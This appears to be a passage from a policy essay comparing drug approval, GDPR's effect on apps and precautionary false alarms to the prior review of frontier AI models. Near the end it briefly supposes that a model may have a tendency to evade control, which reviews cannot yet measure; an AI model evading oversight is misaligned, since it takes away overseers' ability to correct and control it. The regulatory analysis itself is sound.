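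*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) follows 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2%. It estimates that in the long run consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

That last figure is so large because developers can't tell which apps will succeed. If they could, higher costs would only stop them from making apps that few people wanted. If success were pure luck, halving the number of new apps would also halve the number of hits. The data were close to the second case, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year fell by almost the same percentage as the total.

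Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) offered another explanation for the missing apps, which is that Google removed them itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was getting better at detecting copies. Almost 117,000 apps vanished on a single day in March 2018, weeks before the law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its total fell only from 2.03 million to 1.96 million that summer, continuing an earlier decline. The Oxford researchers are probably right about many of the apps whose disappearance the study attributes to the law.

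The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to causes other than the law, because Janßen and colleagues found that new apps fell by about half on Apple's store too. But Apple had begun in 2017 to reject many apps made from templates, so the law may not have caused all of that fall either. Their survey of 650 German developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law clearly kept some apps off the market, but the headline figure of a third is doubtful. Janßen and colleagues also didn't estimate the value of the privacy that users gained.

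### How often precaution has been a false alarm

Critics of precaution also say that authorities often act against dangers that turn out to be imaginary. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had described this way. They counted a case as a false alarm only if an authority had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

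Only four of the 88 cases qualified. In about a third, the danger was real. Some writers had dismissed acid rain, for example, but a 1996 US government assessment found that it had damaged mountain forests in the eastern states. Another third were unsettled. In the rest, no authority had acted, the critics had considered only one of several dangers, or the dispute was about exchanging one risk for another.

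In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that an earlier version of this study labelled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, false alarms would make up almost 40% of the list instead of less than 5%.

Because the list consists of critics' examples, it can show that many of those examples were poor, but not how often precaution goes wrong in general. A product that an authority stopped early and everyone then forgot would probably not be on it.

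Only one of the four false alarms is a clear case of an authority holding back a useful product. The FDA was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs and makes food last longer. In another, the government required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin. The other two involved acting too quickly. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The programme vaccinated 40 million people and caused some deaths.

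Hansen and Tickner also reject Adam Thierer's favourite example, nuclear power. By September 1974, electricity companies had delayed 57 of 191 planned American reactors by a year or more. Fourteen months later, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, they had deferred 122. Hansen and Tickner mainly blame inflation, the cost of borrowing and weak demand for electricity. That weakens Thierer's case but doesn't refute it, because safety rules can make a reactor slower and more expensive to build.

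### Why people notice some errors more than others

A regulator can mistakenly approve a harmful new product or reject a beneficial one, and the public is much more likely to notice the first mistake.

| | The product is safe | The product is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The authority approves it** | Users benefit and rarely think of the authority | Victims know what hurt them, and newspapers report it |
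| **The authority holds it back** | People go without and don't know what they missed | Nobody is hurt, and nobody can name a person who was saved |

Officials who approve drugs have a reason to be too cautious. If they approve a dangerous drug, they may have to face the victims' families at a public hearing. Delaying a good drug for a year may cause more deaths, but these are hard to see because the patients die of their disease, as others did before them. The benefits of caution are just as hard to see, so an authority that prevents disasters may appear to do nothing.

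Peltzman found a possible sign of this in hospitals. After one year, the new drugs of 1960–62 had 14% of their markets outside hospitals but less than 6% inside them. After four years, the hospitals had almost caught up. He suggested that large institutions might be wary because a wrong decision would affect many patients and attract publicity, though he thought their committees might just have been slow.

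Suppose the harm from a dangerous product would be nine times the benefit of a safe one, so that release is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is below 10%. An official who counts all the harm but only a tenth of the benefit lost to delay will refuse whenever the chance is above about 1.1%. A company deciding for itself has the opposite bias, since it counts every day of lost sales but may pay for only part of the harm. If it keeps the whole benefit and bears a tenth of the harm, it will release the product whenever the chance is below about 53%. Moving the decision from a company to an authority can therefore replace a bias toward release with a bias toward refusal.

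The National Academies call it "socially desirable to balance the costs of errors", but that requires someone to be able to count them. Comparing countries can help. Kelsey received a presidential award in 1962 because Americans had seen in Europe what she prevented, and Peltzman used British sales to see what American patients were missing. Patients can also draw attention to a delay if they know what they are waiting for. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The twelve-day delay to GPT-5.6 allowed no comparison between countries, because the public everywhere had to wait.

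### How far these examples apply to AI

| | New drugs | Phone apps | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of change** | A drug can remain useful for decades | Developers update apps often | Developers release new models every few months |
| **Recall** | Stops further use but can't undo injuries | Easy through the app store | Easy for closed models, impossible once weights are public |
| **Moving abroad** | Rarely helps, because each country controls its own market | Rarely helps, because GDPR protects EU residents wherever the developer is | Doesn't avoid rules on sales, but foreign open models cross borders easily |
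| **Agreed test** | Controlled trials | Checks on how an app handles data | None for the most serious risks |
| **Worst outcome** | Death or injury for thousands of patients and their children | Large losses of privacy | Possibly a catastrophe for people who never used the model |

Delay does more harm in AI because the field moves quickly, but how much depends heavily on how a review fits into development. Suppose a company produces a new model every six months and each review takes one month. If the company works on the next model during the review, each model reaches customers a month late, but the delays don't add up. If it has to wait for approval before starting the next model, each cycle takes seven months, and after five years it will have produced eight models instead of ten. A rule that requires approval before training is therefore likely to slow development more than one that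 applies only before release.

The app study supports exempting small developers more than it supports leaving frontier models unregulated. About 200,000 new apps appeared each quarter before the privacy law, mostly from developers who couldn't know whether theirs would succeed. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they can afford lawyers. But a law could cause a similar loss if it also covered the thousands of small firms that adapt those models for particular uses, as Andreessen Horowitz feared SB 1047 would.

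An agreed test can make a strict rule easier to meet. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, could form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. Banning nitrites would have raised the risk of botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead lowered the permitted amount and required a second ingredient that blocks the harmful reaction. It monitored factories and let those that failed correct their methods. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year nearly all bacon had no detectable amount of the cancer-causing chemicals. This worked because inspectors could measure the chemicals in bacon. Nobody can measure a model's tendency to evade control in that way, so a developer that fails a review may not know what to fix.

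A single country also has less control over AI than over drugs. It can stop pharmacies from selling an unapproved medicine, but it can do little about a foreign model that anyone can download. Since 2023, China, where many of the best open models come from, has required its own companies to register chatbots with the government before offering them to the public. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the leading American ones. But the Chinese review focuses largely on political content, so it is weak evidence of how much a demanding safety review would slow developers.

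Only California's new state law has taken effect, less than a year ago, so researchers have had little time to gather evidence on the new American state laws. Peltzman had eight years of figures from after the 1962 law, and Janßen and colleagues had more than a year.

AI differs most from the other products in its worst possible outcome. Peltzman assumed that buyers find out which drugs work and stop paying for the rest, and he warned that his estimate was inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs. A patient can stop taking a bad drug, but someone who catches an engineered virus never chose to use the model that helped make it. His averages are therefore a poor guide to the harm that most worries supporters of prior approval, and to the largest possible benefits, such as a model that finds a cure for a common cancer.
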